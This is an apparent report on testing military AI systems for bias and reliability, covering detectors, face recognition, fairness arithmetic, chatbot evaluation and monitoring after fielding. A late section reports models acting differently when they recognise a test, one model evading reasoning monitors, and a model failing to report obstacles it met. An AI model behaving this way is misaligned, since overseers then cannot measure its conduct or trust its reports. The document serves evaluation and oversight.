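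| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had earlier found the same for each of its 24 best-performing detectors, so the problem is not limited to a few programs.

The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed women more often, and for six of the eight detectors the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Testers who used only daylight images would have found almost no gap. Testers need to compare groups within each important operating condition, which multiplies the number of test cases required.

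The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found an average gap of less than half a percentage point. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often, though for one the gap could be due to chance. In *FACET* (2023), a detector performed worst on people with the darkest skin. A force cannot predict from either result how its own detector will behave, especially from the air. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes how Manzini and Murphy took a detector that had done well on test images and ran it on 18,759 video frames from a real search for a missing person. The detector missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

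### Finding the cause and correcting it

Engineers cannot tell from a gap in error rates alone what they need to fix. Li and colleagues noticed that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to take up small areas of the picture, which suggests that the detectors struggle with small objects. The 2019 comparison raised another possibility, that the training images contained too few children, partly because children are often at school during working hours. A sharper camera or a lower flight should help if size is the cause, but developers need more pictures of children if the cause is the training data. Testers can separate these explanations by comparing children with adults who take up the same number of pixels, because any gap that remains cannot be explained by size alone.

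In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), pedestrian detectors' miss rates were about 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, but only about 5 points higher when an eye, ear or nose was. Military testers might therefore check whether long robes that cover the legs also raise miss rates.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two main errors in face recognition to different causes. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend heavily on how the photographs were taken. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and a fixed camera may photograph a very tall person at a bad angle. False matches between different people occur even with excellent photographs, and may result from too few examples of a group in the training data. Better lighting at a checkpoint would probably reduce failed matches but leave the number of false matches about the same.

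Developers may be able to reduce a skew by training a model for its task. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), the general-purpose language model Gemma mislabelled battles between armed groups as attacks on civilians at a rate of 11% in Nigeria and 18% in Cameroon, and never made the opposite mistake. Models specialised for the subject made the two mistakes about equally often in both countries. Because the comparison is between different models, it does not prove that the specialised training caused the difference.

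After a correction, testers need to measure every group again on new people, because retraining may have moved the errors to another group. They should set a maximum error rate for each group as well as a maximum gap between groups. Otherwise, a developer could close the gap between children and adults by making the detector worse at finding adults. Accuracy and fairness can improve together. Li and colleagues found that in some conditions, such as brighter scenes, detectors missed fewer people and treated groups more equally.

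### Three definitions of equal treatment

Li and colleagues could compare only miss rates. They had labelled only the clearer pedestrians, so a detector that correctly found an unlabelled one would have appeared to raise a false alarm. For a system that sorts people into combatants and civilians, each false positive is a person who belongs to some group, and testers can compare three quantities:

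- Equal false-positive rates mean that the system wrongly flags the same share of civilians in each group.
- Equal hit rates mean that it correctly flags the same share of combatants in each group.
- Equal predictive value means that the same share of its flags is correct in each group.

A system can rarely satisfy all of these definitions of fairness, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose a system scans two groups of 1,000 people, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate in both.

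| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 100 | 20 |
| Civilians | 900 | 980 |
| Combatants flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Civilians flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Predictive value | 67% | 27% |

The system flags civilians at the same rate in both groups, and it also flags combatants at the same rate in both. Yet one-third of its flags in group A fall on civilians, compared with nearly three-quarters in group B.

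To see why, let p be the proportion of combatants in a group, h the hit rate, f the false-positive rate and v the predictive value. Among N people, the system makes h × p × N correct flags and f × (1 − p) × N false ones. By the definition of predictive value, the ratio of false flags to correct flags is (1 − v) / v. Therefore:

f × (1 − p) / (h × p) = (1 − v) / v

and, solving for f:

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × h

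If two groups have the same hit rate and predictive value but different proportions of combatants, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false flags. To raise group B's predictive value to 67% with a hit rate of 90%, engineers would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%. With the false-positive rate still at 5%, the hit rate would have to be 490%, which is impossible.

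*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists had shown that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Both measurements were valid. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive value made unequal error rates unavoidable.

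Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give each person a probability. It concerns three conditions: scores must be calibrated within each group, people who have the property in question must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the property is equally common in both groups. It can approximately meet them only if one of these exceptions is approximately true. The proof holds for any method of scoring, so replacing the software with human analysts would not remove the conflict.

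Someone therefore has to choose among these measures. For civilians, the false-positive rate seems the most relevant, because it is the chance that the system will wrongly flag a civilian from a given group. Operators need the predictive value, since a flag in group B calls for much more corroboration than one in group A. A force could reasonably require low and similar false-positive rates and also tell operators the predictive value in each area. To calculate that value, it would have to estimate how common combatants are in the area, and if the estimate comes from uneven surveillance, the predictive value will be wrong.

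Equal false-positive rates also leave civilians unequally protected if a force scans some groups more often. At a 5% rate, a civilian scanned once has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged. After ten scans, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 40% if the errors were independent, though errors on the same person probably are not.

### How many people the test needs

Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 cases without an error. To show this for every combination of two sexes, three age bands and four regions, testers would need 299 cases for each of 24 subgroups, or 7,176 error-free cases in total. NIST's face-recognition tests use two sexes, five age groups and five regions, so meeting the same standard for all 50 combinations would take 14,950 error-free cases.

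The cases also have to be different people, since a hundred video frames of the same elderly woman provide little more information than one. Measuring hit rates requires combatants from every subgroup, and a force may find hardly any in some subgroups, such as elderly women.

Even an excellent system would probably fail such a test. If its true error rate were 0.1% in every subgroup, a tenth of the permitted rate, each subgroup would have a 26% chance of producing at least one error. On average, about six of the 24 subgroups would have one, and testers might then look for causes of differences that arose by chance. Allowing one error per subgroup would make failure less likely but require 473 people in each, or 11,352 altogether.

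Comparing groups with each other requires a separate sample-size calculation. Testers need about 2,200 civilians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Li and colleagues had labels for 19,524 adults but only 591 children, and their night-time images from European cities contained 68 children. A miss rate of 60% measured on 68 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

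A test with very few errors can make a system look fairer than it has been shown to be. A test with no errors cannot show which groups later errors would affect. It sets only an upper limit on each group's error rate, and that limit is high if the test included few people from the group. An earlier British test of NeoFace, a police face-recognition system, produced one false positive at one setting and none at a stricter one. ID Tech, a trade news site, concluded that this completely ruled out demographic bias, although the results were too limited to show that.

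### Proxies and missing labels

All these calculations assume that testers know who was a combatant and which group each person belonged to. In war they may know neither.

Wrong labels can hide bias from testers. Bruun and Bo warn that a system may mistake armed men for fighters in places where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Suppose 30 of the 49 civilians flagged in group B were hunters, but analysts had recorded them as fighters. The records would then list 50 fighters, 48 of them flagged by the system. The apparent hit rate would be 96% and the apparent false-positive rate 2%. The apparent predictive value would rise from 27% to 72%, higher than in group A. The system would score well on group B because it had made the same mistake as the analysts. To discover the error, testers need evidence from outside the targeting process, such as later investigations on the ground.

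Deleting ethnicity or sex from the data does not solve the problem either. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a model can still reproduce a bias by finding patterns its developers did not notice. A district, a dialect or a type of phone may reveal much the same information. Without group labels, testers also could not detect the bias.

A proxy that seems objective can be skewed too. If a force treated men of military age as suspects, it might use software to estimate ages. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that in NIST's tests, such software tends to overestimate the ages of young people and of East Africans, while its estimates for East Europeans are too low or roughly neutral. A system with these errors would mistake boys for men, probably more often in East Africa. NIST tested the software on photographs such as visa pictures and mugshots, so the results may not hold for drone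 video.

Testers can avoid some of the difficulties with labels by using matched cases, which are pairs of inputs that differ in only one sign of group membership, and comparing the system's answers. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) used this method on 11 language models that classified emergency calls. Adding a demographic detail changed the classification by an average of 0.015 on the study's scale when a call described violence in progress, and by an average of 0.207 when the signs of danger were ambiguous or absent. Religious appearance had a larger effect than gender or race.

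If military systems show bias mainly in doubtful cases, a test made up of obvious ones will find little of it. Testers should therefore include many doubtful cases, such as a man digging beside a road. They can compare matched cases, which differ in one chosen detail, without knowing the right answer, but the comparison shows only the effect of that detail.

### What face-recognition tests have found

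A force might use face recognition to compare people at a checkpoint with a watchlist. In a 2019 study, NIST tested face recognition programs on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Most of the programs made between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men, according to Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties site.

The best programs now make few errors overall. In NIST's update of September 2026, the lowest error rates were 0.20% for pairs of police mugshots and 0.14% for visa photographs compared with pictures taken at a border. Accuracy still depends heavily on the conditions in which a picture is taken. For pictures from self-service kiosks, one program had an error rate of 0.53%, but its closest rivals had rates of about 3.7%. Differences between demographic groups have persisted, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting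 leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

These differences matter more when a program searches a long watchlist. In its demographic tests, NIST sets each program to make 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. If a program compared one face with 1,000 watchlist photographs, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 3% chance of making at least one false match. For a group with ten times the false-match rate, the chance would be about 26%. NIST cautions that some programs search in other ways, so testers have to measure searches directly.

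British police had this problem with a tool that searches the national database of custody photographs. Analysts found that, at one low setting, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Britain's data-protection regulator said it was disappointed that nobody had told it of the bias earlier, in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A military programme could reverse a correction in the same way if commanders judged a system by how many targets it produced.

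The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it said had "no statistically significant" bias. This means only that the test did not detect a gap between groups, so how informative the result is depends on how many people from each group took part.

### Recruitment, medicine and security vetting

Civilian fairness measures are easier to apply when a force makes decisions about its own people. Chouldechova considered equal selection rates well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for them. The four-fifths rule, a rough guide in American anti-discrimination law, says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a recruitment tool recommended 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio would be 60%, and the force should investigate. In targeting, equal selection rates would mean flagging the same share of every population as combatants, regardless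 of how many combatants each contained.

In military medicine, a missed illness often does more harm than an unnecessary second test, so equal hit rates across groups are a natural requirement for a screening tool. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, which gives testers better labels than they are likely to get from a battlefield. The fairness measures still conflict when a disease is more common in one group than another.

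Fairness is harder to measure in security vetting because spies are rare. Suppose there are 10 spies among 100,000 employees, and a screening tool has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate. It would flag 9 spies and about 5,000 loyal employees. Ten spies are too few for comparing hit rates between groups, but testers can compare how often the tool flags loyal employees in each group. Wrongly flagged employees may be able to appeal, and successful appeals give testers corrected labels, but testers can't get corrections this way from civilians killed in air strikes.

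### Bias under the law of war

International humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs armed conflict, does not mention bias. SIPRI examined what bias could mean for three of the law's main requirements.

The principle of distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at military objectives, including combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. A biased system could lead a force to attack civilians who are not. Legal experts disagree about how specific a target description must be. Some doubt that broad profiles are compatible with the individual judgement the law requires, while others think the law leaves forces wide discretion. SIPRI argued that this discretion does not allow forces to use an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors. The principle also protects people who surrender, and experts at SIPRI's workshop warned that a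 weapon trained to recognise only raised arms as surrender might attack people whose culture uses another gesture.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A tool that overlooks disabled people makes the expected harm look smaller. But the legal test is what the commander could reasonably have foreseen, so an undercount does not automatically make an attack unlawful.

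The duty to take precautions is probably the most important one for testing. A force must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify its targets. It can violate this duty through negligence alone. According to SIPRI, the duty arguably extends to design, including the choice of training data and proxies.

Test results also affect what a commander can foresee. A commander who knows that a tool misses 40% of disabled people should expect it to undercount them again. This might give a force a reason not to test, but ignorance would be a weak defence on SIPRI's reading, because leaving certain population groups out of the data would itself show a failure to take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) took the stricter position that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour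 it does not sufficiently understand.

The law also prohibits "adverse distinction", which means discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion. This rule clearly protects prisoners and others in a force's power. Whether it covers the choice of targets is unsettled, and SIPRI urged governments to state their views on this question.

### Objections to testing for fairness

A force can have equal error rates across groups and still kill people unlawfully. If it bombed everyone flagged in the two groups above, it would attack 94 civilians while keeping its false-positive rates equal. A fairness test measures how errors are distributed across a population, but the law requires the force to verify each target and weigh the harm of each attack, whatever the test result. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warned in a policy note that terms such as "bias mitigation" may not match established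 legal standards. In a separate note, HCSS (2025) cautioned that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation. Both warnings seem justified, and they are reasons to keep the legal duties separate from the test while still measuring errors.

Comparing error rates by religion, for example, requires records of people's religion, which a force could also use for profiling. SIPRI acknowledged that making data more representative of a local population may require more surveillance and further intrusion into people's privacy. Testers can reduce the danger of profiling by recruiting volunteers or using matched cases. An independent body could also keep the records and give the force only the error rates. But none of these measures provides the training data that developers would still need to represent the local population.

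Some critics reject AI targeting even if developers correct its biases. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), Acheson, who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, argued that a force might deliberately program a system to target people with certain identities. Acheson compared this to American "signature strikes", drone attacks on people chosen for their observed characteristics without substantial intelligence about who they were. Acheson urged governments to stop bringing AI into military systems.

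Fairness tests cannot adequately address the objection that the targets are wrongly defined. If a force counts every armed man as a fighter, a system that flags every armed man will look accurate, and perhaps fair. But people can apply the same definition without AI, and military organisations made biased decisions long before they had it. Banning the software would remove its speed and scale but would not necessarily change the definition. Testers would need to give the system and unaided analysts the same cases, and score both against labels from an independent source, to find out whether the system is less biased.

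The experts SIPRI consulted accepted part of the criticism. Most would use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores, and only outside populated areas. Deciding whether a person is a lawful target often depends on judging behaviour, and the experts considered such judgements especially vulnerable to bias. The case for fairness testing is stronger for tools that look for civilians near a target, because a force can make these tools better at finding children and wheelchair users without building a profile of the enemy.

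## Testing chatbots and other systems built on language models

Testers can mark a detector's answer to a picture right or wrong, but a chatbot summarising a patrol report could produce many different summaries, a lot of them acceptable. A chatbot is built around a language model, which engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a small change in wording can alter the whole reply.

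Testers also have less control over which version they test, because armed forces mostly rent these models from companies that replace them every few months. GPT-6 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, has knowledge up to April 2026. OpenAI introduced the model's successor that November, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page on an independent testing site, now marks the older model as deprecated. A force that had just finished testing the older model would have to start again with its successor.

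### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. The first chatbot available was Google's Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) announced for 3 million civilian and military personnel. The platform handles unclassified work, including some sensitive material. Interviews for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) suggest that early users mostly used it for administrative tasks, such as emails, award citations, performance reviews and orders. One infantry corporal used it to write standard procedures for his company, and warned that people had to check its facts.

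The Pentagon announced the launch under its new name, War Department (2025). It reported a security certification and claimed that linking the chatbot to Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It gave no error rates or bias test results. A security certification concerns data protection, so it is not evidence that the chatbot's answers are true. The Pentagon may have run accuracy tests without publishing the results, but it did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions.

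A defence official told DefenseScoop that the chatbot drew on stored web pages by default, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy". The official preferred earlier military chatbots, which looked things up in documents that users had chosen. Testers could examine the disagreement between the department and the official by asking the same military questions with the web pages turned on, turned off, and replaced by a chosen set of documents.

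Suppliers' own tests may not cover military uses. An official at Anthropic, an American AI company, said the company had not validated that its model could reliably compile target lists, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. Anthropic could not see how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that planners had used them for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

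### Factual accuracy and guessing

The simplest tests use questions with one short answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 such questions to each model, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models could not search for answers and were told to answer only if confident. The correct answer to one question, about the heating value of a type of coke, was 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. An answer of 25 counted as partly correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

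Most tests report only the share of correct answers. A guess can raise that score and never lowers it, so developers who train for a high score may teach the model to guess. AA-Omniscience also subtracts wrong answers:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of questions the model got wrong divided by the number it did not get fully right. It measures guessing, but is easily mistaken for the share of the model's answers that are false.

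Hallucination rates differ greatly among leading models. In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. Its Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the best net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. The table gives approximate results per 1,000 questions, calculated from these figures.

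| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 585 |
| Incorrect | 220 | 45 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 100 | 370 |

Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but 24% of its clearly right or wrong answers were wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the net benefit is 680 − 220k for Claude Fable 5.1 and 585 − 45k for Gemini 4 Carbon, so Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if k is below about 0.54.

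The net score sets k at 1 for every question. In general, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. A force could reasonably use a low k for brainstorming and a high one for intelligence summaries.

Declining to answer does not lower a model's score. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36. The best score has since risen from 4.8 to 54, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. But the test measures what models can answer from memory, while GenAI.mil's chatbot can search. None of the six subject areas is military, and in 2025 different models led in different areas. A force therefore needs its own questions on doctrine and equipment, and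 should test models with the search tools its staff will use.

### Checking claims against sources

Testers split a model's report into separate claims and check each one against the document cited for it. They need to measure both the share of claims that the sources support and the share of important facts that the report includes. If they measured only the first, a model could score perfectly by writing one supported sentence.

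Small error rates add up in long documents. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, a report with 40 claims has only a 45% chance of containing no unsupported ones. A test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's new model passed this test more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

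Someone has to decide which errors are material, because a wrong grid reference could be fatal while a wrong date in a unit history may not matter. The method also can't detect a false source. If a chatbot accurately reports an enemy's propaganda and cites the right web page, every claim will pass, so testers have to grade the sources separately.

### Asking the same question again

The largest study of models' answers to repeated military questions is about nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences. They put each prompt to each model five times, for about 380,000 responses.

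In half of the scenarios, which concerned escalation, the model had to recommend whether to avoid escalation or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of responses that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these responses recommended only a threat, and every model recommended using nuclear force in under 2% of its responses.

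A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options for each run, which could explain some of the disagreement, although they found that models favoured particular positions only slightly.

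A staff officer who asks once sees only one of these answers. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time, a tester who asks five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it. The tester would have to ask 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same formula that gives the number of trials for a reliability test. A consistent model isn't necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

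When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points, and the rates for GPT and GLM rose by about 4 points. The other five models showed no significant change.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare but may differ from the advice a model would give freely. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option, and models chose it in 19% of escalation responses. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether five human advisers would agree more often. Suppliers have since released newer models.

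In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, so a tester who left out deadlines would have badly misjudged it. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate win rates precisely. Every opponent was also a model, so the games do not show how a model would affect a human staff's decisions.

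### Changing the country or the person

Testers check for national bias with matched cases that differ only in the country. In the nuclear study, models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues did not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

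Before measuring bias, testers have to decide what an unbiased answer would be. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguished equal treatment from accurate description. Equal treatment is the obvious standard for people. For example, a performance review should not change when "he" is replaced with "she". But countries behave differently from one another, so a model that predicts their behaviour should be accurate about each.

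Choi and colleagues compared models with official records. In one test, a model voted as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 resolutions that had failed. It scored +1 if it voted in favour where the country had voted against, −1 for the opposite error, and half a point if one of the two votes was an abstention. Across five tests, the four models tended to make China and Russia look more opposed than the baselines, and Britain, France and the United States more supportive. Because the voting test adds up positive and negative scores, a model that made many errors in both directions could still score zero, so testers should also report the total number of errors.

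Equal treatment is again the right standard for legal questions, since the same act should be a war crime whoever commits it. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models pairs of invented conflicts in which the aggressor and the victim swapped places. It scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for differences such as loaded wording and uneven legal standards. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

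The researchers also reworded the opening sentence without changing the countries, and the answers still differed considerably. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added another 1.24 points on average. Without the reworded prompts, a tester might have mistaken all the difference for national bias. In some cases a model rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, as one version of the Chinese model Qwen did in 22% of those pairs.

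*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple prompts meant to reduce bias had a limited effect.

Testers could check GenAI.mil's performance reviews in the same way. They would submit one service record many times, sometimes as a man's and sometimes as a woman's, along with reworded versions to measure ordinary variation. They should include many middling records, because bias may appear mainly in doubtful cases, as it did when language models classified emergency calls.

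### When one model grades another

People cannot easily read and score thousands of long answers, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Abboud and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and checked its scoring. Hiding the countries' names from it made little difference. A second judge, GLM-4.7, ranked the models in almost the same order but scored them 1.5 to 2.2 points higher, a gap larger than most of the national biases they were measuring.

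Two people also scored 50 pairs independently. By a version of Cohen's kappa, their agreement with each other was 0.75, and Claude's agreement with them was 0.50. The sample deliberately included hard cases; on randomly chosen pairs, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. A judge this good is useful for comparing models, but a pass mark such as "a bias score below 3" would be unwise, because whether a model passes could depend on the judge.

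Grading short factual answers against a known correct answer requires less judgement. Even so, Jackson and colleagues compared several possible graders with human marking before choosing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models being tested. A force that uses a model to grade answers should have people grade a random sample of the same answers, and repeat this whenever the grading model changes.

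### Red teaming and bias bounties

Red teams try to make a chatbot fail, for example by asking misleading questions. A tester might slip a false detail into a medical question. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, researchers in 2025 found that widely used chatbots often repeated and elaborated on such details, and that a simple built-in warning meaningfully reduced the problem.

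In January 2025, the Pentagon announced the results of a red-teaming exercise with its own medical staff. Its AI office worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to test two possible uses, a chatbot that gives medical advice and a tool that summarises clinical notes. More than 200 volunteer clinicians and health analysts tested three well-known models, whose names the organisers hid to prevent bias, and used fictional patients to protect privacy. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare* (2025). A spokesperson said these included demographic bias but gave few details.

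The number of findings does not show how often the chatbots failed. If each of 200 people had 20 conversations, 800 findings would mean one for every five conversations. With 200 conversations each, it would be one for every 50. The published account also does not break the findings down by model or severity. Red teamers look for trouble, so a failure rate based on their questions may overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that researchers who asked five chatbots health questions acknowledged this problem.

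A red team can also miss rare failures that would happen often in a widely used system. If each of GenAI.mil's 3 million potential users asked one question a day, a failure that occurred once in 10,000 questions would happen about 300 times a day. A test of 4,000 ordinary questions would have a 67% chance of missing it.

In a bias bounty, an organisation pays people who demonstrate a bias, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. The Pentagon held a red-teaming exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. It called the exercise valuable, but the results do not appear to be public. Payment can attract people with different backgrounds and skills, though it may encourage them to submit many trivial findings. The organisers should say beforehand what counts as bias,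 and rerun each winning prompt to see whether the result was a fluke.

After the medical exercise, the Pentagon planned to turn the findings into standard test sets for future suppliers and to write a guide for other parts of the department. Standard tests would make the work repeatable, but suppliers could train their models on any questions that leaked.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test about 13% of the time in 2025, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with suspicious or fake content. The model then said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved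 more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier models, so test recognition explained only part of its improvement.

OpenAI reported the same problem in its November 2026 system card, a document describing a model's risks and test results. According to the card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These signs give only a minimum estimate of test awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

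The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's tests of whether they behave as intended, but GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to report obstacles it had met. If a chatbot could not open one of 12 files and summarised the other 11 without mentioning this, every claim in the summary might still be correct. Testers would catch the omission only if they had planted the unreadable file.

Running more tests does not correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and 5% of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.5% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 60% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.3%, less than half the real rate. A multiple-choice question about whether North Korea should use nuclear weapons is probably easy to recognise as a test, and nobody knows how much this affected the escalation results.

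Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using real staff work, with its typing errors and irrelevant attachments. They can also compare test results with records of the model's behavior in service. Anthropic's method of suppressing internal patterns requires access to the model's inner workings. A force that rents a model usually lacks that access, so it would have to require such tests in the supplier's contract.

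## Testing after a system is fielded

A system can pass all its tests and become unreliable months later because the enemy changes its camouflage, a new camera replaces the old one, or the supplier updates the software. The Department of Defense therefore warns programmes that they will have to keep funding test teams and equipment they might otherwise cut back after fielding.

In continuous testing, testers record what the system does and watch for changes in its inputs. They check a sample of its outputs against ground truth and rerun a fixed set of tests after every update. They decide in advance which results will lead them to retest the system, restrict its use or withdraw it.

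### Keeping usable records

A useful record links the input, the model version, the output, the operator's decision and what was actually there. Engineers have to plan for this recording when they design the system. The Department of Defense notes that detecting drift may require recording equipment that no single mission needs, so designers have to weigh that equipment against other demands.

A raid in Syria shows why these links matter. In October 2019, American forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and the two friends who died beside him were farm labourers on their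 way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, testers who checked only a log of the detector's outputs would count this as a success, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and would miss the error people made about its passengers.

Sometimes the military cannot tell whether AI was involved in a strike. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official at Central Command, which runs American operations there, said that Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played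 any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. As a result, nobody can establish whether the death resulted from an error by Maven. A remedy seems feasible, since the agency that runs Maven already puts a standard label on intelligence products made by AI, but the label would have to stay with a target through to the strike record.

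Operators' decisions can give an early warning without any ground truth. If they reject 5% of flags in January and 30% in March, something has changed, although the change may be in the operators rather than the system. A fall in rejections is also ambiguous, because the system may have improved or people may have stopped checking. A Pentagon checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells projects to monitor the system for drift and users for lost skills, errors and misuse.

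Testers should not count a flag as correct just because an operator accepted it. If operators accepted flags without checking them, testers would count the system's mistakes as correct, and developers who retrained the model on those decisions would build the same mistakes into the next version.

### Changed inputs and changed meaning

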